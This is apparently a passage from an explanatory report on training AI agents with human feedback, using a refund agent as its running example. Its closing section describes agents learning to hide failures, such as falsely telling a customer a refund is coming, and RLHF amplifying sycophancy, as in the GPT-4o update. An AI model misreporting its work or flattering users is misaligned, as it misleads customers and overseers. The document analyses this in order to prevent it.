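MacGlashan and colleagues argued that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with feedback about whether an action is the right one, about its immediate reward or about its advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three types of feedback.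 This matters in practice because a new trainer may use any of the three without knowing that they differ.

### When praise fades

By the eighth week the refund agent handles damaged goods well, and the support lead stops clicking the thumbs-up. If she gives no feedback at all, the agent's behaviour stays the same under both TAMER and COACH, but for different reasons. TAMER skips the update because a missing score carries no information, since the trainer may have looked away or left because she was satisfied. In COACH, silence counts as a zero, which means the action was about as good as the agent's usual behaviour, so nothing needs to change.

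The difference matters when praise weakens before it stops. Say the support lead used to give +4 for refunding a damaged item and +2 for passing it to a person, and a TAMER agent has learned to predict exactly those scores. She now gives the routine refund a perfunctory +1. If the agent corrects half its error each time, its prediction for refunding drops from 4 to 2.5, then to 1.75 after another +1. That is below the 2 it predicts for passing the case on, so it starts sending damaged items to her team, even though she praised the right action both times. Under COACH, each +1 would have made refunding slightly more likely.

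MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. But after they gave it a single reward for staying, weaker than the earlier burst, it drove forward. COACH did not have this problem and learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which teaching strategies the method supported, so a domain expert might have been slower.

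A manager can't see which interpretation her software uses, and if the software is carelessly designed, simply leaving cases unrated can do harm too. If a developer stored every unrated case as a score of 0 and trained a TAMER-style predictor on those scores, two unrated refunds would lower the prediction from 4 to 2 and then to 1. The support lead should ask the supplier what happens to cases she doesn't rate.

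### Another method called COACH

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar used the same name, COACH, for a different method, "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". Its trainer tells the agent which way to change an action rather than how good the action was, for example "steer more to the left" or, in the refund case, "offer a larger goodwill credit".

According to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), the agent learns from this advice both a policy and a prediction of the advice the person will give in each situation. The prediction sets the size of the correction. If the support lead has said "more" almost every time a delivery arrived broken, the agent strongly predicts "more" and raises the credit by perhaps £10. If she has alternated between "more" and "less", the prediction is close to zero and the agent adjusts the credit by perhaps £1, since the amount is presumably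 about right already.

Directions such as "more" work for quantities like a credit or a discount, but they have no meaning for a choice between refunding, refusing and passing on a request. Two methods share the name COACH, one that takes verdicts and one that takes directions, so someone who reads that "COACH" performed well in a study should check which one it used.

### How people actually teach

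Researchers knew before TAMER or COACH that people's feedback doesn't fit the assumptions built into learning algorithms. The classic study is *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. They could only send a score between −1 and 1 with the mouse, optionally attached to an object, and the robot treated it as an ordinary reward for what had just happened. All but one succeeded. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so they weren't all beginners.

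Many of them used the scores to suggest what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, when the only sensible meaning was "use this next". The algorithm could not use the reward as guidance and credited it to past actions. The support lead might do the same by giving approval when the agent opens a customer's photo of a broken toaster, hoping to encourage the refund. The software would count her approval as a reward for opening photos.

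They also scored generously. On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was mostly making mistakes. Some said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on negative scores because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them. How much generous scoring harms learning depends on the algorithm. Adding the same half point to every action's score doesn't change how a TAMER agent ranks the actions its trainer has scored, but under MacGlashan's COACH, praising a mediocre action makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

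The evidence is mixed on whether people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less, and most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't get any better. Thomaz and colleagues also expected a decline but found that the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Their robot tended to improve in sudden jumps after a restart, and participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many participants attached scores to particular objects at first but stopped when this made no difference. A manager who sees no effect from her ratings will probably stop giving them too, even if the system is storing them for later.

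### Comparing results

Asking which of two results is better avoids the question of what a +3 means, and it leaves no room for praising everything. The previous section described a way to set the weights of a reward from such choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers go further and use the choices to train a separate model, the reward model, which gives a number to any behaviour it is shown. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to the choices:

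P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two results. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person chooses A. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula allows for slips and changes of mind by including a chance of choosing the lower-reward result, which is 27% when the gap is 1.

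Training adjusts the rewards so that the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made, and surprising choices change the rewards more. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance and the support lead chooses A. The prediction was 27 percentage points too low, so in the simplest version of the update, rA rises by 0.27 and rB falls by 0.27. The gap between them grows to 1.54, and the predicted chance of A rises to 82%. If she had chosen B, rA would have fallen by 0.73 and rB would have risen by 0.73, making the gap −0.46 and the predicted chance of A 39%. Real systems take much smaller steps and spread them over many comparisons. Once the reward model is finished, the agent trains to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

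The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the support lead compares two replies that both wrongly refuse a refund and picks the more polite one, the model learns that politeness is good, but not that both refusals were wrong, unless other comparisons include a correct decision.

The main drawback of comparisons is how many are needed. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that earlier researchers needed more than 700 to teach a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward. A person can make several hundred comparisons of short video clips in an hour. But if reading two refund conversations takes two minutes, 700 comparisons take more than 23 hours.

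Kompatscher and colleagues built a tool to get more information from each judgement. It arranges up to about 200 recorded behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones side by side. The person selects two groups, watches the clips, removes any that don't belong and says which group is better. The tool turns this answer into several pairwise preferences. It also suggests which groups to compare, based on where the outputs of several copies of the reward model differ most, and shows which comparisons the person has already made.

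Ten people used both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison to teach a one-legged simulated robot to hop forward, with 21 minutes of feedback for each. All ten worked with reinforcement learning daily and had an average of 2.5 years' experience, so they were not laypeople.

| | Pairwise comparison | Group comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
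| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Rated easier to use | Yes | No |

The difference in average reward between group and pairwise comparison is 60.9%. FCAI's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish research centre where some of the team work, gives this as "up to 60%", but it is an average. Group comparison produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, and pairwise comparison did better in some of the others. Kompatscher and colleagues say their sample is too small to claim statistical significance. Participants found the group tool more efficient and useful but also more tiring. The person who trained the study's best robot used the group tool, but still called pairwise comparison less demanding.

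The larger figure in the paper's abstract, 69.34%, comes from simulated users on six tasks. The simulated user of the interactive tool chose comparisons using each behaviour's true reward, which a real person would have to judge by eye. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come from collecting more preferences in the same time. That would still help an expert with an hour to spare, if she could take in a group of cases at a glance. However, Kompatscher and colleagues designed the tool for behaviour that can be shown as video or images, and a folder of refund conversations has no obvious visual equivalent.

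### Copying demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, the expert does the task and the agent copies her. The usual objective is to make the agent's action as close as possible to hers in every recorded situation:

minimise Σ ‖a − π(s)‖

The sum runs over the demonstrated situations, *a* is what the person did in situation *s*, and π(s) is what the agent would do. No one has to score anything, and an office may already have thousands of demonstrations in its archive of closed cases.

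Copying has three well-known weaknesses. A small error can take the agent into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger one. For example, it might ask a customer an odd question and get an answer that no employee has ever handled. The agent can also base its decisions on something irrelevant. If the retailer's staff usually requested a photo only after they had decided to pay, the agent might wrongly infer that photos cause refunds. Finally, the agent copies employees' mistakes, including refunds that a tired employee wrongly refused.

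*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) combines demonstrations with plain-language instructions to reduce these problems. A language model turns the instructions into a small program that determines which factors the agent may consider and how they are connected. For instance, "Slow down before turns" links the target speed to the bend ahead. The demonstrations then set the strengths of the connections, such as how much to slow down. With few connections, the agent has fewer opportunities to rely on irrelevant factors.

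They tested it with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Each person taught an agent to drive in a racing game. Half gave both instructions and demonstrations, while the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. After practising with the game controller, participants could demonstrate, retrain and test as often as they liked, and they decided when the agent was good enough. They could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on the agent's speed.

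The two groups' agents did about equally well on the track where they had trained, with average speeds of 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. But the group with instructions needed about 44% less demonstration data, and its agents did better in new conditions. Their average speed was higher by 8.1 on unfamiliar tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions and 11.0 when the researchers added random noise to the controls. All three differences were statistically significant, though the estimates are rough (for unfamiliar tracks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 14.4).

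The participants' instructions improved the agents' performance beyond what the language model's existing knowledge of driving could provide. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having the model write a program without any human instructions and training that program on the same participants' demonstrations. The resulting agents did worse in every condition. The instructions were short, at about 55 tokens (word fragments) per person, and some were as plain as "Stay within the grey track".

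The participants could not tell how well their agents would generalise. Those who gave instructions rated their agents higher on the familiar track than the other group did. On unfamiliar tracks, the two groups' agents differed significantly in performance, but the participants' expectations did not differ significantly. A support lead may be just as unsure how her agent will handle a kind of complaint she has never shown it.

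The researchers also excluded one participant whose agent drove more slowly than a program that only steered left. This is a normal way to deal with an outlier, but a retailer would want to know how often teaching fails that badly. Another limit is that the method treats every demonstration as a correct example of the instruction. If a person says "go fast" while driving slowly, the agent learns that this speed is fast, and it can't act on "go faster than I did". A retailer's agent trained this way would copy the habits of whoever decided the example cases, even if the instructions asked for something better.

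### Matching the signal to the expert

Scores, comparisons and demonstrations require different abilities, and few domain experts have all of them. Knox and Stone give the example that most people could not fly a simulated helicopter but can see whether it is flying well. Conversely, a retired claims handler may be able to decide any case put in front of her but unable to explain how she does it.

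| Signal | Suits an expert who | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Score | can judge one action soon after it happens | the result appears weeks later, or her standards drift |
| Corrective advice | knows that an amount is too high or too low | the agent chooses between separate options |
| Comparison | can rank two finished results but has no scale for them | each result takes long to read, or both are wrong |
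| Demonstration | does the task well herself | her past decisions contain the errors she wants to remove |
| Demonstration with instructions | does the task well and can name what matters | the agent should do better than she does |

This table is based mostly on reasoning about how the methods work. None of the studies had the same domain experts teach with all five signals and compared the results, and none had people teach an agent their own job. The participants were crowdworkers, students and other volunteers, or people who work with reinforcement learning.

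Refund decisions also differ from games in how soon their results appear. A Tetris trainer sees the result of a move at once. In the faster car task, TAMER only had to spread each score over the actions of the last fraction of a second, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The support lead may not learn that a refusal was wrong until the customer complains a month later. Knox and Stone left such delayed results for future work.

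Delay is also a problem when people score an agent relative to its current behaviour. In the experiments, the agent changed while the trainer watched, but a supplier that retrains a commercial agent may first collect ratings for weeks, from many customers with different standards. In March, a customer might have praised the agent for passing on a claim for a damaged item because that was better than refusing it. If the supplier trains on that praise in May, when the agent already refunds most damaged items, the praise pushes the agent in the wrong direction.

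To move InterPReT from a game to a physical robot, Zhu and colleagues would first have to convert camera images into named features such as lane markings. A refund request doesn't need this step because it already comes with a delivery date, a price and perhaps a box the customer ticked for damage. A language model could connect these fields according to the support lead's instructions, and her past decisions could set the weights. This seems the most promising of the methods for her, but it is untested on such cases.

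The games also supplied a true score, which the researchers used to check whether the teaching had worked. The retailer has no such score, so the support lead would need a scored test made of past requests the agent never trained on.

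## Coaching in words and edits

A support lead can use a score of −1 to tell her refund agent that it was wrong to refuse a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, but not to explain why. She can give the reason in a sentence: "We don't apply the 30 days to things that break in the post." If the agent learns that properly, it will also make the right decision when a toaster or blender arrives broken next month.

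Most commercial coaching tools store such a comment, or a rule made from it, and include it in the model's input in later cases rather than retraining the model. The software has to interpret the comment, determine which cases it covers and which part of the agent should change, store the result, and retrieve it when a matching case comes in. Someone then has to test whether the agent behaves differently. Most of the published detail on these steps comes from companies that sell the tools, and their product pages are better evidence of what the features do than of how well coaching works.

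A correction made in passing may never enter this process. *Coaching within a conversation*, ThoughtSpot's guide to an agent that answers questions about company data, describes a button for saving such corrections. After correcting the agent in the chat, the user clicks "Add to Coaching" and can edit the question and answer before confirming that the agent should remember them.

### From comment to rule

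People write comments for readers who know the background, so the software has to fill in what they left out. *Coaching*, documentation from the conversational-agent company ElevenLabs, describes a tool that gives this job to a second agent called the coach, which never talks to customers. The support lead highlights a message in a past conversation and asks the coach what went wrong. The coach can read the refund agent's instructions, memories and procedures. It then proposes a change, with a rationale and a *diff*, which shows the exact words it would add or remove. The change takes effect only if she approves it. ElevenLabs labels the tool an alpha version and expects to keep changing it.

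Her approval is a useful safeguard only if she reads the wording closely. Suppose the proposal is "Refund damaged goods whatever the date". It sounds like what she wrote, but it leaves out "in the post", so a customer who drops a blender eleven months after buying it would get a refund.

The software also has to give the rule a *scope*, the set of future cases it should affect. Ada's *Coaching tools*, the documentation for a customer-service agent, describes a field labelled "When replying to", which appears when the support lead clicks on one of the agent's decisions in a transcript. The software fills in a guess at the kind of request, which the lead can change.

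A bad guess can make the agent refuse valid refunds or pay invalid ones. In a hypothetical month, the retailer receives 200 refund requests after day 30. Thirty are for goods that broke in the post, including four kettles. If the field reads "customer reports a cracked kettle", the agent correctly refunds the four kettles but still refuses the other 26 customers whose goods broke. If it reads "customer asks for a late refund", the agent refunds all 30, but also the 170 customers who aren't entitled to a refund.

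*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, the data company Databricks' account of a method it sells, treats scope as one of two main technical problems. In its example, an agent answers a question about dates with a function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which its users prefer. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The comment should affect the answer to every later question about database queries, but not the choice of software for drawing a chart. Databricks' agent keeps all past comments in memory and searches for the relevant ones for each new question.

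Ada recommends putting rules that apply to every conversation in a separate set of general instructions. These rules can also backfire. Intercom warns users of its customer-service agent, Fin, against telling it to always include a complete, clickable web address, because a model forced to write out an address may garble a real one or invent a page that doesn't exist.

### Where the rule goes

An agent that gives a wrong refund decision may have found the wrong policy document, misread the right one, called the wrong tool or phrased its reply badly. In Ada, the person coaching the agent chooses the remedy. The coach can adjust the message with up to 500 characters of instructions, point the agent to a particular help article, or have it hand the case to a person. The coach can also make it run a particular software tool or follow one of two kinds of predefined routine.

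Two examples in Ada's *Best practices* show why the choice of remedy matters. In one, an agent hands customers to a person whenever they might need a replacement bank card, and the remedy is to give the agent the article on reshipping cards. In the other, an agent responds to a cancellation request with a vague offer to connect the customer with support. The handover is fine in this case, so the remedy is a better message before the agent hands the customer over.

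The support lead could easily choose the wrong correction. If she coaches the agent only on its message, it may promise a refund for the broken toaster without running the payment tool. If a hard limit blocks every refund after day 30, a developer has to change the limit before coaching can work.

Databricks calls this step *assignment* and tries to automate it. Its agent has separate components for writing search queries, retrieving documents and composing answers, and each can adapt to relevant feedback. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the PostgreSQL comment changes both the search query and the answer. If it changed only the answer, the agent might have to compose a PostgreSQL answer from documents about another system.

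Written rules are unsuitable for some requirements. According to Intercom's documentation for Fin, ordinary guidance can't guarantee that a required disclaimer will appear in a reply. Intercom tells users to put the exact wording in a procedure, which is a more tightly controlled set of steps, and to avoid phrases such as "for example" because the model may then write its own version.

### Rules that contradict each other

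Suppose the agent's memory already contains the entry "Refuse refunds after 30 days". If a customer reports on day 40 that a toaster arrived broken, the new rule contradicts that entry, and the agent could follow either. The support lead would do better to add the exception to the old entry than to create a second one.

ElevenLabs stores each memory as a one-sentence summary, which the agent uses for searching, and a longer text containing the policy. Editing a memory creates a new version, and a memory can have an expiry date, which would suit a rule for the Christmas season. If someone changes a memory while a proposed change to it is waiting for approval, the proposal becomes stale and the manager has to start again. ElevenLabs leaves it to people to review the memories for duplicates and outdated information.

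Myke (2025) warns in *5 ways to start coaching your AI agent for optimal performance* that too many coaching rules can conflict and make an agent's behaviour worse. Myke, who works at Ada and has managed such agents, recommends coaching in response to patterns instead of correcting every one-off mistake. That seems sensible for tone but risky for rare, expensive errors, and she lists refund policies among the areas where an agent must always be accurate.

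Databricks similarly warns that Genie, its agent for questions about data, may struggle to prioritise when it has too many written instructions, especially in long conversations. Fin accepts up to 1,000 pieces of guidance of up to 2,500 characters each. That is too much text to check for contradictions by reading, so Intercom provides a writing assistant that checks new guidance for conflicts and ambiguity. In an earlier help page, Intercom also advised users to put specific rules above general ones.

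### Rules the agent never retrieves

A well-written rule in the right place still has no effect if the agent doesn't find it. At each turn of a conversation, Intercom's agent Fin selects the rules that look relevant, and it may miss a live, correctly configured rule. Intercom describes this as inherent to how guidance works, not a configuration error.

A customer might first ask how long refunds take, then give an order number, and only mention in his third message that the blender's jug arrived broken. By then the agent may already have told him he is too late. Even if the agent retrieved the rule in 90% of relevant cases, it would miss three of the month's 30 customers.

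Intercom suggests concrete examples and short rules with a single purpose. Where a rule must apply reliably, it recommends an *audience*, a condition based on stored data such as the customer's country. Fin never receives guidance meant for a different audience. This works for "customers in France", but the agent usually learns that a jug broke in the post from what the customer writes. It might be safer in such cases to have the agent ask. One rule in Fin's documentation has the agent ask for the purchase date if a customer requests a refund without giving one. The support lead could add to it "and ask what condition the goods arrived in".

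The tools make it hard to notice when an agent fails to apply a rule. Ada lists the conversations in which the agent used a piece of coaching, and a reviewer can refine its scope by answering "Should this coaching have been applied here?" Reviewers can catch a rule applied too widely this way, but the list omits conversations where the agent should have used the rule and didn't. The support lead would have to find those among the refusals.

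Fin's reports have a similar gap. They show how often the agent applied a rule and what share of those conversations it resolved or passed to the team. The share resolved is close to the closure rate, so it can be high even when the agent hasn't done well. Ada's coaching page doesn't yet report effects on results.

The order of saving and testing also varies. With Fin, the support lead can preview a rule before publishing it. Ada's instructions have her save the coaching to the agent's memory and then open a test conversation. In Databricks' product, guidelines apply as soon as someone saves them, according to *Use Knowledge Assistant to create a high-quality chatbot over your documents*. If the agent is already serving customers, a bad rule could affect some of them before she finishes testing it. Even experts who only want to comment on answers need Databricks' broad "Can Manage" permission,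 which also lets them edit the agent's configuration and set other people's permissions.

Repeating the corrected case is a weak test, because the agent may have learned only that case. ThoughtSpot's *Coaching best practices* recommends asking similar questions that the agent hasn't been coached on. To test a refund rule for damaged goods, an expert could ask about a shattered blender jug, and then about an undamaged blender to check that the agent doesn't apply the rule too broadly.

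### What Databricks measured

Databricks tested its method on questions about its own documentation. Its team wrote short comments on a small set of the agent's answers, based on expert expectations defined in advance. The agent then answered questions it had not seen before, and language models graded the answers on two measures:

- *Feedback adherence* is how well an answer meets the experts' specific expectations. It rose from 11.7% without any comments to nearly 80% with 32.
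- *Answer completeness* is how well an answer matches a reference answer. It rose by 12 percentage points with up to 32 comments.

Databricks reports a large improvement after as few as four comments, which is encouraging for a manager with little time. The questions were new, so the agent must have applied the comments to other cases. Completeness also rose, which suggests that the comments did not cause the agent to leave out correct information.

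The adherence figure is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that hasn't been told of an expectation will usually fail to meet it, so a low starting score was almost certain. The rival systems in the comparison received no feedback, so the test doesn't show whether they would have learned more slowly. All the questions came from one subject, and 32 comments by a single team are unlikely to contradict each other much. A support desk with several coaches and changing policies would be a harder test. Databricks also quotes a customer who claims a 40% increase in answer accuracy, but doesn't explain how the customer measured it.

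### Coaching during live work

The best evidence from a working support operation comes from Airbnb, where Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 customer-support employees give feedback while handling real cases. The "agent" in the title of their paper, *Agent-in-the-Loop*, is the human employee. The software suggests replies and the employee decides what to send, so the software has less freedom than an agent that pays refunds by itself.

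For each case, employees did four things:

1. They compared two suggested replies and marked how much better one was.
2. They recorded whether they would use the reply, and explained why in their own words.
3. They scored how relevant the software's source documents were.
4. They pointed out missing knowledge, such as a policy or an unwritten practice that they had relied on.

Each employee annotated about 11 cases a day, and together they covered more than 5,000. At that rate, 40 people would need only about 11 or 12 working days. Zhao and colleagues say the employees stayed about as productive as coworkers who weren't annotating, but give no figures. Employees had hours to answer each customer, so the extra work may be harder to fit into live chat.

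Airbnb previously collected such judgements after the fact, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and took three months to update the models. The new system shortened the cycle to weeks. These updates change the models' weights, whereas storing a rule does not.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Before training | Trained on after-the-fact feedback | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found among the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
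| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between documents cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The paper's headline gains, which compare the last column with the first, are 11.7% for documents found, 14.8% for the precision of the top eight and 8.4% for helpfulness. Much of that came from training on feedback of any kind, since the older, after-the-fact feedback produced about 40% to 70% of the gain, depending on the measure. The test cases came from the live system, which may have favoured the models trained on its data.

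People preferred the newly trained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the original model's in 33%. Employees' use of the suggestions rose by 4.5%. This gain is modest, but it reflects what people did at work, not only what they said they liked.

Live feedback also matched what employees told customers more closely. When reviewers compared the feedback with employees' answers, the agreement score for document relevance was 0.923 with live feedback and 0.436 with the older method. This is probably because an employee who has just answered a customer knows which documents she used.

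In a further trial with about 2,000 cases, the researchers compared feedback given during a case with feedback given afterward. The timing made a significant difference only for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate notes and 63.9% for delayed ones. The retailer's exemption for broken goods is this kind of knowledge. The support lead can probably leave her ratings until the afternoon, but she should write down an unwritten rule as soon as she notices she is using it.

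Training a model on the replies that employees preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap with people's citations from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that employees had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the overlap to 0.137. Whether an employee would send a reply seems to be a stricter test than whether she prefers it to another.

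The researchers also used a language model to filter out feedback that looked inconsistent. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples before they trained the document search and 34.5% before they trained the model that writes replies. It improved the search and the citations but made little difference otherwise. A manager should know how many examples were discarded before she asks her team for more.

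### Why useful feedback is scarce

Airbnb's employees gave feedback because it was part of their job. People give little when nobody asks them to. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dataset in which only 38,992 of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, a share the paper gives as 3.89%. Much of that feedback was no more specific than "wrong". Many users presumably asked one question and got a good enough answer, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% held back a correction. Still, it suggests that a company can't count on finding useful comments in its chat logs.

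To find out what gets in the way, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five had little experience of using such tools for complex tasks, and they included school teachers and retired people. The researchers identified four barriers, each with a fault on the model's side and a reaction on the person's:

- *Common ground*: the model drifts away from the goal, and the person starts a new chat or does the work herself.
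- *Verifiability*: the model makes things up, and checking it takes so much effort that the person stops checking properly.
- *Communication*: the model doesn't ask what an unclear comment means, and the person struggles to put the problem into words.
- *Informativeness*: the model does too much or too little, and the person replies with something like "try again".

The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, because they didn't know they could correct the model. One said ChatGPT had never asked for feedback. A retailer could remove that obstacle with a five-minute demonstration.

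Participants' comments were also nearly always about the answer in front of them, and seldom explained how the model should approach that kind of work in general. Such comments may be enough to fix one email, but a coach needs to state the rule behind the correction.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with seven aids (the paper's introduction counts six). Users could comment on highlighted passages, undo changes, use one-click templates and compare versions side by side. They could also open a panel where the model asked clarifying questions, get suggestions on a comment before sending it, and ask the model how it had interpreted their feedback. Twenty people recruited through technology companies and universities each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

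| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Comments that said what to change | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Clearly worded comments | 78% | 85% | No |
| Characters per comment | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the output (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |
| Perceived productivity (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |

People targeted their comments better but were no more satisfied with the final text. The increase in length may be overstated, because the software added highlighted passages and their comments to the user's message, and the character count may include those passages. Participants reported more mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that it was still up to them to give the right feedback. Participants also still sent vague requests such as "Need one more version".

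FeedbackGPT didn't learn from one task to the next, so the effort users put into feedback could improve only the current draft. A comment that improves the next 30 refund decisions might feel more worthwhile, but the support lead would need to see the improvement. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing users how a system uses their feedback beyond the immediate reply.

### Which kind of text is worth the effort

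Writing a full explanation takes longer than clicking "no". In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of the extra time. Participants checked short, often incorrect descriptions of video clips. For example, a description might say a person is carrying bags of books upstairs when the clip shows paper towels. Each participant used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. The analysis covers 136 people with a median age of 20, who took part for extra credit and reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes.

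The researchers then used the feedback to train two models that judge whether a description matches its video.

| Feedback | Time needed | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Least | 80% | 65% |
| Marking wrong words | A little more | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | Much more | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Much more | 90% | 75% |

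Free-text feedback gave the most accurate models, but yes-or-no feedback achieved most of the improvement with a fraction of the effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and was no better, perhaps because people disagreed about which words to mark.

Free text was also the hardest to keep up. Its quality was highest for the first three quarters of the session, then fell below that of marking or replacing words. Participants began to write faster, so they were probably putting in less effort. If this happens within half an hour, a support lead who spends a Friday afternoon explaining every correction should expect her last explanations to be poor. She could write a few full explanations first, then correct the agent's replies directly.

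Volunteers checking videos for course credit are in a very different position from a manager whose own customers are waiting. The model test also used only ten clips. In the prompts that the paper describes, the model read the reviewer's comment together with the description it had to judge, so the accuracy figures partly measure how well a model uses a comment supplied with the description, which is easier than applying an old comment to a new case.

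The researchers also tried to get the benefits of free text without the work by having a language model turn the simpler kinds of feedback into full sentences, then training the two models on those. This helped with word replacements, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68% to 82%. But its accuracy fell from 65% to 26% with yes-or-no answers, because the language model had no information about what was wrong and made up plausible reasons.

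A coach agent that expands a manager's comments could make the same mistake. If the support lead only clicks thumbs-down on the refused kettle refund and leaves the software to explain why, it may write a rule telling the agent to refuse more politely. An edit gives the software more information. She could change "Unfortunately, your request is outside our 30-day limit" to "We'll refund your kettle today", and add "because it broke in the post".

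## Unwanted effects of feedback on agents and people

Suppose the payment system returns an error, but the refund agent tells the customer that her money is on its way. She clicks thumbs-up, closes the chat, and notices ten days later that nothing has arrived. If the agent learns from customers' ratings, her thumbs-up rewarded it for hiding a failure.

An agent can learn to hide its errors regularly if the people who rate it can't see some of them, replies that hide an error score higher than replies that admit it, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is only a proxy for good work.

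### How training amplifies a bias

The most studied example is *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a bias in people's ratings grows during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the idealised version of that training, the probability of each reply changes like this:

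π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave reply *y* before training, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the reward learned from people's choices. β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the retailer allows refunds for 60 days. Before training, the agent agrees with such claims 20% of the time and corrects the rest. If the learned reward for agreeing is higher by 1, raters choose the agreeable reply 73% of the time under the preference formula given earlier. After training, the agent agrees 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 2 and 83% with β at 3. If raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, the agent would agree only 8% of the time with β at 1.

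Training can turn a moderate bias among raters into a strong habit in the agent. When training is light, the agent shifts towards whichever replies earn more reward on average, those that agree with a false claim or those that don't. When training is stronger, a few agreeable replies with very high rewards can make the agent more agreeable even if such replies earn less on average. An agent that almost never agreed with false claims before training changes little, because there are few such replies to amplify. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between the two kinds of reply were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

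### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. In this early assessment, OpenAI also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. It published no figures that separate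 these causes, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Managers can learn at least as much from the failure of the review before release. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions. Such user trials normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so similar feedback helped both to train the model and to judge it.

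OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases because of testers' concerns even when user trials look good. If a support lead's agent gets better customer ratings after an update, but her most experienced colleague thinks its replies have become slippery, she should probably side with the colleague until someone has checked the cases.

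### Errors that people stop noticing

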